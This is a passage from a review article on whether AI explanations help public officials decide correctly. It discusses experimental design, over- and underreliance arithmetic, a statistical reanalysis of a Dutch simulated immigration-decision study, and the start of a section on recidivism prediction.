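# Do AI explanations help officials decide correctly? Evidence from simulated cases and field trials

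## How to test whether an explanation improves a decision

Decision support is software that recommends a decision, or predicts something relevant to it, but leaves the final decision to a person. Public bodies use it for permits, benefits, bail and police patrols. Some systems show only the recommendation, while others add an explanation of why the system made it, such as the rule it applied or the facts of the case that most influenced it. The usual hope is that seeing the reasons will help officials accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

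A planning officer in an English council might use PlanAssist, a tool developed by Google DeepMind and the UK government, for routine checks on a householder application, such as one for a rear extension. The lead image in GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form under a green stamp that reads "Recommended Approval - for planner review". *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that the tool cuts assessment times by up to 58%, and GadgetBond reports an expansion to 12 more councils. The 58% figure measures speed, not whether officers decide correctly.

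Three questions about correctness are easy to confuse. Do officers decide better with the AI's recommendation than without it? Does adding an explanation to the recommendation improve their decisions? And do officers using the system decide better than the council would by following every recommendation?

To test whether advice helps, a researcher compares an unaided group, who see only the application, with an advice-only group, who also see the AI's recommendation. To test whether the explanation adds anything, the researcher compares the advice-only group with an explained-advice group, who see the same recommendations, including any errors, along with explanations. Comparing participants with the AI alone requires no additional participants, because the researcher can score the recommendations on the same cases as though someone had followed all of them.

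Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the person with AI to do better than both the unaided person and the AI alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that meeting even this standard guarantees little. A Person and an AI that both perform poorly can meet it and still perform poorly together, the size of the gain does not count, and nobody can confirm that the standard has been met until the right answers are known.

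In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared people deciding unaided, with AI advice only, and with explained AI advice, though the task was far from government work. The 102 online participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI was right about three-quarters of the meals. Participants were right 46% of the time unaided, 68% with advice only, and 74% with explained advice. The advice therefore raised accuracy by 22 points and the explanation added another 6, which left participants one point below the AI alone. Without the advice-only group, the whole 28-point gain would have seemed to come from the explanation. The unaided and advice-only groups had only 18 and 19 members, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain,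 but the main differences were again significant when the team repeated the experiment.

### Why the official keeps the final say

There are reasons to keep an official even if the system scores higher alone. One is accountability, since a person has to answer for a refusal. Another is the hope that the official will catch errors. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call overriding wrong recommendations a central promise of keeping a human in the loop. An official who has visited the site may also have information that never reached the system.

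Human oversight of high-risk AI systems is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, using any available "interpretation tools", and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Researchers usually use the term to mean following a computer's advice instead of checking other evidence. Article 14 does not set a standard for how often overrides should be correct.

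The duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside regulated products such as machinery and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

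### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the system recommends refusing the rear extension. It might display the rule it applied: the extension is deeper than the limit for a terraced house. The officer can then check whether the limit is the right one and whether the drawings exceed it. A feature attribution instead lists the facts of the case that raised or lowered the prediction, and by how much. The officer might see that depth counted heavily towards refusal and the lack of objections slightly against it, but the list doesn't show whether those facts should have affected the prediction.

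Other systems show examples they treat as similar, such as four earlier applications with their outcomes. A counterfactual names a change that would have reversed the recommendation, such as taking half a metre off the depth. Written reasons are a paragraph of ordinary prose, like one a colleague might put in the file. A language model can now produce them for any case, but they may read well without accurately describing the computation behind the recommendation.

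A confidence score such as "80% sure" gives the officer an idea of how much weight the recommendation deserves, and perhaps of which files to read twice, but it contains no claim about the extension that the officer could check against the drawings. An explanation, by contrast, can make an error visible. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and participants could catch the mistake by comparing the plate with the example photographs beside it. If an experiment adds a confidence score and an explanation together, its result measures only their combined effect.

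### Who gets what, and for how long

In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition. Nothing carries over between conditions, but the groups must be large enough for differences between people to even out. In a within-subjects design, each participant works under several conditions and serves as their own comparison. This takes fewer people but allows carry-over, where what participants learn in one condition affects their decisions in the next. An officer who has spent the morning reading which rule settles each application will still know the rules in the afternoon, when the explanations are gone, so the measured benefit of the explanations shrinks. Varying the order of conditions between participants balances out practice and fatigue, but participants still remember what they learned. Buçinca and colleagues combined the two designs. Separate groups made unaided,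 advice-only and explained decisions, and everyone in the explained group saw two kinds of explanation.

Some researchers have participants decide each case alone, then decide it again after seeing the AI's advice. This shows directly which participants changed their decisions, but some of the changes might have come from a second look alone. The procedure also differs from ordinary office work, where officials usually see the recommendation from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used this two-step procedure and only four showed the advice at once (some did both). Committing to an answer first may also improve decisions, as an earlier experiment cited by Buçinca and colleagues found, so the procedure can affect the decisions it is meant to measure.

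Researchers also have to choose what to randomise. If they randomise individual cases, each application is randomly assigned to be decided with or without assistance, and the same officer handles both kinds. This design is efficient and can work with a single decision-maker, but it assumes that what the officer sees on one case doesn't affect the next decision. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model several ways this assumption could fail. A judge who sees a risk score on only a few cases may ignore it for consistency, then start to heed it once it appears on most cases. A judge who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings heeds them less as they become more frequent, and one who learns of the system's mistakes gives its later predictions less weight. In all of these models, the experimenter's choices, such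 as the share of cases that carry a score, change the size of the effect.

Randomly assigning each official to one condition for the whole trial lets habits form as they would in real use. But officials in the same office talk to each other and may compete for the same inspectors or hospital beds. If this could affect the results, the researcher has to randomise whole offices. Offices are few and differ from one another, so the estimate will be imprecise unless many take part.

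Wang and Baiocchi (2026) give the most thorough treatment of habit in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance published since 2023. An AI tool did the search and the first reading, and one author corrected the extracted data. Of these trials, 189 randomised people, 52 randomised single decisions, and 11 randomised groups of people, such as sites. All the trials exposed at least some participants to the algorithm repeatedly, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with exposure or persisted afterwards.

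Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of assistance into two parts. The immediate effect is the difference assistance makes the first time someone receives it. The habituation effect is the difference between having had it all along and getting it for the first time now. The sum of the two is the global effect, which an agency wants to know before it turns a system on for everybody. A separate skilling effect compares people who have just lost the assistance with people who never had it. If it is negative, people have become worse at doing the job unaided.

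In one example from their model of growing automation bias, an AI is right 80% of the time, and officers who have long used it on every case agree with it 20 percentage points more often than they did at first, whether or not it is right. Switching from disagreeing to agreeing raises the chance that a yes-or-no decision is right from 20% to 80%, so the habit adds 12 points to accuracy. In a long trial that randomises single cases at even odds, officers get half the exposure and form half the habit, so the trial understates the benefit by 6 points. In their model of alert fatigue, people follow the system less after each mistake they see, so the trial overstates the benefit.

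They propose giving some people assistance throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times. In their simulations of automation bias, this design needed about 175 decision-makers to give a smaller overall error than randomising cases when the habit was 20 points, and about 833 when it was 10 points. The median trial in their review had 89. They compare assistance with no assistance, but explanations raise the same difficulty. An officer may read the first twenty explanations carefully and barely glance at the next two hundred, so a one-hour experiment will record only the careful reading.

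Most experiments are short and artificial. Three-quarters of the trials in the review took place in a laboratory or used vignettes, which are short invented or adapted cases. With vignettes, the researcher knows the right answer, decides how often the AI errs, and can give everyone the same case, as in a Dutch experiment on asylum and residence decisions. But vignettes leave out the backlog, the applicant across the desk and the consequences of a mistake. The participants are often not officials either. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were novices. Live trials test officials under the pressures of their actual work, but researchers often can't establish which decisions were right. A council never learns how a refused extension would have affected the neighbours' light, and a court cannot observe whether a defendant it detained would have offended if released.

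### Trust, satisfaction and agreement

Many evaluations of explanations have used questionnaires about trust, which are easier to run than these tests. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude to the system as a whole, from reliance, the act of following or overriding a recommendation. People may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time.

A council that chooses software by a satisfaction survey may pick explanations that leave people less accurate when the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, participants saw two kinds of explanation. One listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, from which the answer followed as if by a rule. The other showed photographs of similar plates. Participants trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred them. Overall accuracy was about the same with both,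 but when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the photographs.

The rate at which officials agree with the AI is hardly more informative, though it looks more objective. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right on seven and the official follows it on seven. If the official follows the AI only when it is right, all ten decisions are correct. If all three overrides reject correct recommendations, only four decisions are correct. An agreement rate of 70% can therefore go with accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%, and an official who chose the overrides at random would average 58%. Because the AI in the example is right more often than not, an explanation that merely makes officials follow it more often will also raise accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its errors.

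Agreement with the AI should be measured separately for right and wrong advice. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice, but researchers do not use the terms uniformly. Schoeffer and colleagues speak of overreliance when the overall rate of agreement exceeds the AI's accuracy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists that definition beside others, including a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that in the two-step procedure, reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first answer already matches the advice, so those cases are excluded. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. These losses need different remedies. Telling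 officers to be more sceptical changes how often they override the AI, but doesn't help them recognise which advice is wrong.

### The arithmetic of a joint decision

Three numbers are enough to settle whether the pair beats the AI alone. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *r* be the share of final decisions that are right when the AI is right, and *c* the share that are right when the AI is wrong. Underreliance lowers *r*, and overreliance lowers *c*. The accuracy of the pair is

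*ar* + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Since the AI alone scores *a*, the pair does better only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a*(1 − *r*).

An official improves on the AI's accuracy only by correcting more wrong recommendations than the number of right ones they overturn. For example, an official might keep 95% of the right recommendations and correct half of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, this official corrects 10 errors in every 100 decisions and introduces 4. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same official corrects 2.5 and introduces 4.75. The two are equal when the AI is right about 91% of the time, and above that accuracy this official makes the system worse.

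| Case | *a* | *r* | *c* | Pair | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately accurate AI | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Highly accurate AI | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9275 | 0.95 |
| Moderately accurate AI, with an explanation that makes the official more critical | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.856 | 0.80 |

In the bottom row, the explanation helps the official catch 60% of the AI's errors, up from 50%, but it also leads the official to reject more correct recommendations, so *r* falls by three points. Because only a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, the ten-point gain adds 2 correct decisions per 100, while the three-point loss removes 2.4. Accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.856. The explanation would still look successful in a study that reported only overreliance. It would also look successful in a study that compared agreement with the AI's accuracy, because the official now follows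 about 82% of recommendations, down from 86% and closer to the supposed ideal of 80%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, a one-point loss on *r* would cancel a 19-point gain on *c*.

The results of the meal experiment fit the formula closely. With photographs of similar plates, participants were right on 78% of the plates where the AI was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. In every 100 decisions, they corrected 15.8 of the AI's errors and introduced 16.5 new ones, so they were slightly less accurate than the AI alone. With the ingredient lists, they corrected 12 errors and introduced about 14.

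In practice, *r* and *c* change as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to see, and Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems, so a value of 0.5 for *c* at 95% accuracy is probably too high. The formula also gives every mistake equal weight, although wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals seldom do equal harm, and the overall result can be good even when decisions are worse for one group of applicants.

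*c* is hard to measure. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review asked each participant for 28 decisions. If the AI is right 80% of the time, each participant has only five or six chances to catch an error.

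## Simulated asylum and residence decisions in the Netherlands

In 2010 the Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service (IND), which decides who may live in the Netherlands, began using an automated decision system. Like many Dutch municipalities, the IND used business rules, instructions that people write from the law for a computer to apply. Ten years later these agencies were considering whether to switch to machine learning, which finds patterns in past decisions but usually can't show how it reached a recommendation. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues compared the two on simulated immigration cases in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020; in print 2022).

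Participants made the most correct decisions with an algorithm whose rules they could read, somewhat fewer with machine learning, and the fewest unaided. Janssen and colleagues conclude that explainable AI, combined with experience, helps people detect wrong suggestions. The scores are good evidence that participants did better with an algorithm than without one, but much weaker evidence that explanations helped them catch more errors.

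### How business rules differ from machine learning

A business rule has the form "if the applicant meets these conditions, grant the permit". Because people wrote the rules, the software can display the ones it applied and the facts that triggered them. *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) calls this a trace explanation, the earliest kind that expert systems offered. A machine-learning model holds statistical relations between the facts of past applications and their outcomes rather than readable rules, so any explanation has to come from a separate analysis of the model. According to the paper, it usually takes an expert to interpret such explanations, and experts can interpret them differently.

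Rule-based and machine learning systems both make mistakes. People who write rules may misinterpret the law, and they rarely manage to code every exception. Large sets of rules are also hard to check for conflicts. Machine learning can reproduce the errors and discrimination in its training data, and it performs poorly on unusual cases.

Displayed rules reveal some mistakes more easily than others, depending on where the mistake came from. Suppose a rule refuses a residence permit to anyone who earns less than a set amount. If a clerk has typed the income wrongly, an official can compare the figure on the screen with the payslip. If the rule covers only employees and the applicant is a student, the official may notice that it doesn't apply. But if the law exempts some applicants and nobody coded the exemption, the displayed reasoning looks complete, and only an official who already knows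 about the exemption can spot the omission.

### The cases and the people who decided them

Janssen and colleagues based 30 cases on public information about the IND's procedures. The relevant facts included the applicant's country of origin, age, profession, income and reasons for coming, and sometimes religion or political convictions. The researchers used only cases in which nobody had contested the decision, so that each had a correct answer under the legislation. Participants had to grant or refuse every application and could not ask for more information or set a case aside.

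In the unaided condition, participants saw the case and an explanation of how to decide it. In the business rules condition, they also saw a recommendation and could look up the rules and input data behind it. In the machine learning condition, they saw a recommendation with a certainty score, and could check the recommendation only by studying the case themselves. All participants received the relevant legislation beforehand. The researchers did not tell them how often the algorithms erred, and gave no feedback on their decisions during the session.

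Half of the suggestions were wrong, and both algorithms made the same number of errors. To produce these errors, the researchers wrote cases with exceptions and ambiguous phrases that the rules could not handle, and trained the machine-learning model partly on skewed data. They also entered false data, applied some rules where they did not fit, and withheld relevant circumstances from the algorithms.

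Janssen and colleagues could not recruit enough IND staff, so they used students in master's programmes that prepare people for government work. Most were between 22 and 30 years old. A few civil servants from a large administrative organisation also tried the experiment. The researchers saw no reason to think that the civil servants' results differed from the students', but had too few civil servants to test this.

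The researchers classed international students as "experienced" because they had applied for a visa, and later defined the experienced participants as those who had applied for a Dutch residence permit. Most of this group had therefore dealt with the immigration service as applicants and had never decided a case. About a quarter of the students claimed experience in public administration, but "experienced" in the results does not mainly refer to that.

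The number of participants is unclear. Janssen and colleagues write that they continued "until we had 30 experienced and nonexperienced participants in total", and their set-up table lists 30 experienced and 30 inexperienced participants under each of the three conditions. That could mean 180 people who each worked under one condition, or 60 who each worked under all three. The procedure as described suggests 60, because a participant's cases came sometimes with an algorithm and sometimes without. But the statistical analysis treats the scores as coming from 180 separate people, and the timing also fits 180 better. The fastest participants finished in 20 minutes, which allows 40 seconds per case if each person decided 30 cases, but only 13 seconds if each decided 90.

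How far one can trust the comparison depends on whether 60 people worked under all three conditions or 180 people worked in separate groups. If the same people worked under all three, carry-over between conditions could have hidden part of the benefit of the rules. If the groups were separate, they may have differed from the start. Janssen and colleagues call their study a quasi-experiment, and they describe randomising the order of the cases but not randomly assigning people to conditions.

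### The scores

| Average correct out of 30 | No algorithm | Machine learning | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |
| Variance of the scores, all | 15.69 | 9.04 | 8.30 |

Participants decided 77% of cases correctly unaided, 82% with machine learning and 86% with business rules. Following every recommendation would have given 50%. The results meet the standard for complementarity, since assisted participants did better than both unaided participants and the AI alone. However, they do so only in comparison with an AI that was right in half of cases, which no agency would deploy.

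The spread of scores also narrowed, which Janssen and colleagues take as a sign that algorithms help people decide more consistently. But the spread depends only on how many cases each participant got right, not which ones. Two officials who each decide 24 of 30 cases correctly have the same score, but they disagree about 12 applicants if their errors fall on different cases.

### Whether the rules exposed errors

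When half the advice is wrong, overall accuracy is the average of *r* (accuracy when the advice is right) and *c* (accuracy when it is wrong). Accuracy with business rules was 86%, so *r* + *c* = 1.72. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, *c* must be at least 0.72.

Several combinations would produce the published average of 25.80. Participants with business rules may have accepted every correct recommendation and corrected 72% of the wrong ones. They may instead have been right 86% of the time whether the advice was right or wrong, or they may have corrected every wrong recommendation but rejected 28% of the right ones. The 72% at the lower end of that range is below the unaided score of 77%, so in that case the wrong recommendations could have misled some people who would have decided correctly on their own.

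The comparison between the two algorithms has the same gap. Janssen and colleagues infer from the higher total of correct decisions that people identified more mistakes with business rules than with machine learning. But the same totals would result if both groups corrected 75% of the wrong recommendations, and participants accepted 89% of the right recommendations from machine learning and 97% of those from the business rules. In that case, visible rules would have made people more willing to accept right recommendations without helping them find more mistakes.

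Even so, *c* might have risen. The 77% is an average over all 30 cases, and those with wrong advice may have been harder, because the researchers built many of the errors around exceptions and ambiguous wording. If unaided participants were right on only 65% of those cases, a *c* of 0.72 would be an improvement. Scores for each case, or at least separate scores for cases with right and wrong advice, would show whether *c* rose, but the article includes neither.

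*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separate scores for right and wrong advice in an experiment with explanations in ordinary language. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of participants who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% correctly overrode it without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So explanations can improve performance without helping people recognise bad advice. Janssen and colleagues' participants may have responded differently, but their totals are consistent with the same pattern.

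An agency would need to know how often participants accepted right advice and how often they corrected wrong advice, because its own system would presumably be right far more than half the time. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and *r* and *c* stay the same. If participants accept all the right advice and correct 72% of the wrong advice, they decide 97% of cases correctly. If they correct all the wrong advice but accept only 72% of the right advice, they decide 75% correctly, far worse than the system alone.

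### Why advice that was wrong half the time helped

It is odd that the algorithms helped at all. A yes-or-no recommendation that is wrong half the time, with errors spread evenly across applications that should succeed and applications that should fail, gives no information about the right answer. A participant who would be right 77% of the time alone, but blindly followed such recommendations on a fifth of the cases, would drop to about 72%. Participants instead gained between 5 and 9 percentage points, so something other than the accuracy of the advice must have helped them.

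The rules and input data on the business-rules screen may explain why it helped. Unaided participants had the legislation but had to find the provisions that mattered for each case. The screen brought some of those provisions together, and participants could work through them like a checklist while ignoring the recommendation. This might have helped whether the recommendation was right or wrong. It cannot explain why machine learning helped, because the machine-learning screen displayed no rules.

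The machine-learning screen did have a certainty score, which would be useful if it was usually lower for wrong suggestions. Janssen and colleagues do not report the scores, so we cannot check whether it was. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that such scores may not improve decisions. People predicted whether someone's income was above $50,000. According to Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, certainty scores helped them adjust their trust in the advice but did not make their decisions more accurate.

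Both algorithms also gave the task more structure. Participants with a recommendation could start from a definite answer and look for reasons it might be wrong, instead of having to reach a decision from a description and a body of law. This could have been most helpful to people who would otherwise have decided hastily or lost track of the conditions. The variance in scores among inexperienced participants fits this explanation. It fell from 14.92 unaided to 7.43 with machine learning and 6.37 with business rules, much as one would expect if the lowest scores had risen. Scores bunch together as they approach the maximum of 30, but that explains only a small part of the fall.

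Dropout may also have contributed. Several participants quit because the experiment took too long, and some because they disliked having to choose without investigating further. Janssen and colleagues do not report how many left under each condition. If weaker participants were more likely to abandon the cases with an algorithm, those who remained would have scored higher even if the algorithm had no effect.

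The added structure seems the most likely source of the 1.45 extra correct decisions with machine learning, and the content of the rules may explain the further 1.15 with business rules, but this is a guess from averages. Testing a group that saw the rules and input data without a recommendation would have shown how much the rules contributed by themselves. Recording the time spent on each case would have shown whether a recommendation made people more careful. The researchers did not measure time, though they had the impression that it differed between the algorithms.

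### The statistics recalculated

Janssen and colleagues tested their results with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between conditions by a measure of chance variation. The resulting ratio, *F*, is large when the conditions differ by more than chance would usually produce. With three fixed kinds of support and 180 separate participants, the appropriate divisor is the variance among people in the same group, 8.33. However, the published *F* values for experience and type of support match division by 1.18, the figure in the published table for the interaction, which measures whether the effect of an algorithm depends on experience.

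| Effect | Published *F* | Published *p* | Recalculated *F* | Recalculated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 421.42 | 0.002 | 59.6 | below 0.001 |
| Type of support | 86.42 | 0.011 | 12.2 | below 0.001 |
| Interaction | 0.14 | 0.868 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The corrected *F* values for experience and type of support are much smaller than the published ones but are stronger evidence, and both effects remain clearly significant. The corrected values use the within-group variance, which has 174 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind an estimate). The published values use the interaction figure, which has only two, so their *p* values are modest even though the *F* values are enormous.

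The interaction value in the published table also needs correcting, because it does not agree with the published averages. Those averages imply an *F* of about 0.6, which is still far from significant. The table of variances gives 11.67 for experienced participants as a whole, but the figures for the three conditions imply about 7.7. Neither mistake changes the main results.

The overall test shows only that accuracy differed somewhere among the three kinds of support. The evidence for a difference between business rules and machine learning, which is the comparison relevant to explanations, is much weaker. That difference was 1.15 decisions out of 30, with a standard error of about 0.53 (*t* = 2.2, *p* ≈ 0.03) and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 2.2 decisions.

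Comparing the three conditions in pairs takes three tests, and each additional test increases the chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each *p* value by the number of comparisons, raises the *p* value for business rules versus machine learning from 0.03 to about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Holm's procedure, which is less strict, leaves it at 0.03 because the other two comparisons have smaller *p* values. The advantage of business rules over machine learning is therefore borderline, but the advantage of either algorithm over no algorithm remains significant after both corrections.

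These recalculations assume 180 separate people. If 60 people each worked under all three conditions, the analysis should compare each person's scores across conditions. That might strengthen the evidence for a difference between the algorithms, depending on how strongly people's scores correlated across conditions, which the article does not report. The comparison would still not rule out the possibility that working under one condition affected people's decisions in the next.

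Even a reliable difference would not isolate the effect of explanation. The business-rules screen showed rules and input data, while the machine-learning screen showed a certainty score instead. The algorithms also made different kinds of mistakes. They made the same number, but Janssen and colleagues do not state that they were wrong on the same cases, so one algorithm's errors may have been easier to spot. A cleaner test would have included a group that saw only the advice from the business rules.

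An experiment by Van der Waa and colleagues came closer to that design. They gave people AI advice on the right insulin dose for a patient with diabetes, either alone, with a rule or with similar past situations. According to Haag's summary, the explanations made participants rely more on the AI but did not significantly change accuracy. Choosing an insulin dose is very different from judging an asylum claim, but the result is a reason not to assume that the visible rules produced the advantage in the Dutch experiment.

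### What experience added

Experience made a larger difference than either algorithm. Experienced participants averaged 26.21 correct decisions, compared with 22.89 for inexperienced participants. Experienced participants working unaided averaged 25.20, more than inexperienced participants averaged with business rules.

Janssen and colleagues describe understanding combined with experience as the most important factor in making correct decisions with an algorithm. In their results, though, the benefits of experience and visible rules seem to have added together without strengthening each other. With the business rules, experienced participants made 2.07 more correct decisions than in the unaided condition, while inexperienced participants made 3.13 more. Compared with machine learning, the rules added 1.10 correct decisions for the experienced group and 1.20 for the inexperienced group.

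The experienced and inexperienced groups may have benefited unequally from the rules, even though the interaction was not significant. With groups of 30, the difference in gain is uncertain by about two decisions either way, so the experienced group could have benefited slightly more or considerably less. But the averages provide no evidence for the combination that Janssen and colleagues emphasise.

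They also conclude that experienced participants were better at detecting wrong decisions by the algorithms. But the experienced group's lead was largest without an algorithm, at 4.0 decisions, compared with about 3.0 with either algorithm. Participants in the unaided condition had no advice to check, so the lead looks more like general knowledge of the permit system, or more careful attention to the cases, than skill at checking algorithms. Experienced participants may have had that skill too, but showing it would again require separate results for right and wrong advice.

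These figures may not reflect the value of an experienced caseworker, because international students may have differed from Dutch students in many ways besides having filled in an application. An IND study of its own staff found that asylum decisions had become more complicated while average experience had fallen, mainly because the service had hired many people in a short time. The experiment cannot show how much accuracy the service loses when it hires new staff, or whether visible rules would make up for that loss.

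### From the simulation to the immigration service

A score of 86% on uncontested cases may overstate how well people would do on real ones. For *De wisselvalligheid van de twijfel*, Mascini asked 98 IND caseworkers to decide the same asylum application. They differed in how far they took its information for granted and in what they decided. Mascini traced these differences to work pressure, political opinions, professional background and how caseworkers saw their role, among other things. Where experienced staff disagree about the right answer, an experimenter cannot easily count correct decisions. By leaving such cases out, Janssen and colleagues could measure accuracy, but they also removed much of what makes asylum work difficult. They acknowledge excluding ambiguous situations and recommend studying them.

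Neither screen resembled what asylum staff at the IND now use. In its 2026 account of its AI use, the IND says it has no high-risk AI systems yet and uses AI only for support tasks such as recognising and classifying documents. It also uses fixed-rule software, which it does not count as AI, for administrative and repetitive work. Staff always make the decision. The IND is testing two assistants that can summarise documents, one with about 100 employees and the other with about 130, but has not yet evaluated them.

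Asylum caseworkers have been able to use a search tool called Case Matcher since 2021. According to the Algorithm Register's *Case Matcher* entry, the tool finds earlier applications that contain the caseworker's search terms and ranks them by likely relevance. The caseworker may reuse the legal grounds of an old decision but must apply current policy, which may have changed since. The tool does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application, so officials cannot err by accepting a wrong recommendation from it, but they can still err by relying on an old case that is only superficially similar.

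British caseworkers use tools that raise a similar problem. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, an account by the campaign group Open Rights Group, describes one system that summarises asylum interviews and another that answers questions about country policy. Both use the language model GPT-4o, and the Home Office had rolled them out by April 2026. Open Rights Group warns that they may leave out relevant facts. An official who reads an incomplete summary has no recommendation to override and may not suspect that a fact is missing. Janssen and colleagues' results apply more directly to software that proposes a decision than to these tools.

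### The advice to governments

Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was simple and could be called a set-up for making wrong decisions. They add that real systems should be right more often, that real officials can usually investigate further, and that better screens might draw attention to likely mistakes. They defend the design as a good indication of what might happen under time pressure, but they do not describe any time limit. They also did not examine whether participants improved with practice, although some participants thought they had.

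The researchers mainly recommend that governments not rush to replace business rules with machine learning, because this may reduce explainability and lead to worse decisions. Accountability may be reason enough to prefer rules, since an official can cite them when an applicant asks why the service refused a permit. But the recommendation goes further than the evidence on accuracy. The experiment fixed the error rate at 50% for both algorithms, so it could not show which would be right more often on an agency's actual caseload.

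That difference could outweigh the benefit of visible rules. Suppose officials accept 97% of the right recommendations from either system. They correct 75% of the errors when they can see the rules, but only 50% of machine learning errors. If the business rules are right on 85% of cases and machine learning on 95%, officials decide about 94% of cases correctly with the rules and about 95% with machine learning. If the two systems are equally accurate, officials decide more cases correctly with the rules. An agency would therefore have to measure both systems on its own cases before choosing.

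Janssen and colleagues also suggest involving more than one person in each decision, because nobody in the experiment detected every mistake. They did not test this, but no case was "dominated by incorrect decisions", which suggests that a majority vote among the participants would have been right on nearly all of them. Three people who are each right 86% of the time and make their errors independently would reach the right majority decision about 95% of the time. The gain would be smaller if all three saw the same wrong recommendation, because it could mislead them all. A reviewer who decides before seeing the recommendation would protect better against this.

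They also recommend training, better data, checks that prevent or detect mistakes, and manual handling of exceptional cases. These precautions are sensible, but the experiment did not compare trained with untrained participants or test any of the checks. Exceptional cases can be sent to a person only if someone, or some program, recognises them as exceptions. A business-rules system that lacks the relevant exception will process the case as an ordinary one.

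### Later work

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, either with students or with immigration officials. A related study, *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested whether explaining an automated decision makes the public trust it more. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat that study, by Fang and colleagues in 2025, with a mixed outcome. The replication confirmed that explanations increased trust, but differed from the original on whether access to information about the algorithm also mattered. Neither study tested whether officials decide correctly.

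Haag's 2026 meta-analysis of 27 articles also omits the experiment. The meta-analysis excludes studies in which the same participants worked under several kinds of support, so a reviewer would need to establish whether 60 or 180 people took part to decide whether the experiment qualifies. Experiments with Dutch police officers give better evidence of how working officials respond to explained advice.

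Janssen is more doubtful about explanations in later work with de Bruijn and Warnier. The three focus on whether the public will accept an explained decision, and argue that an explanation may fail because people lack the expertise to judge it or because they dispute the values behind the decision. One of their examples is a British system that sorted visa applications by how much scrutiny they needed. The government defended it by saying that caseworkers still made the final decision. De Bruijn and colleagues reply that the sorting may weaken caseworkers' critical thinking and that caseworkers may lack the ability or the freedom to contest the result, and displaying a rule would not give them that freedom.

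## Simulated recidivism and parole decisions

The Dutch experiment had no group that saw the rule-based advice without the rules. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) included such a group in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, where people predicted recidivism (whether someone who has been arrested will reoffend). They found no clear evidence that showing reasons improved the predictions. A 2026 parole experiment tested another kind of explanation, which showed whether the system treated ethnic groups equally instead of why it made a recommendation. The researchers report fairer decisions, but chance could account for the whole improvement.

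### Rules that explain a prediction

Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and divided them into six groups of 50. Three groups predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years, using facts such as age, current charge and number of previous offences. The records came from a dataset on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The other three groups used census records to predict whether people had high incomes. For each task, one group worked unaided, one received AI advice without explanations and one received AI advice with explanations. Everyone decided 50 cases, split evenly between the two possible answers, and learned after each decision whether it was right.

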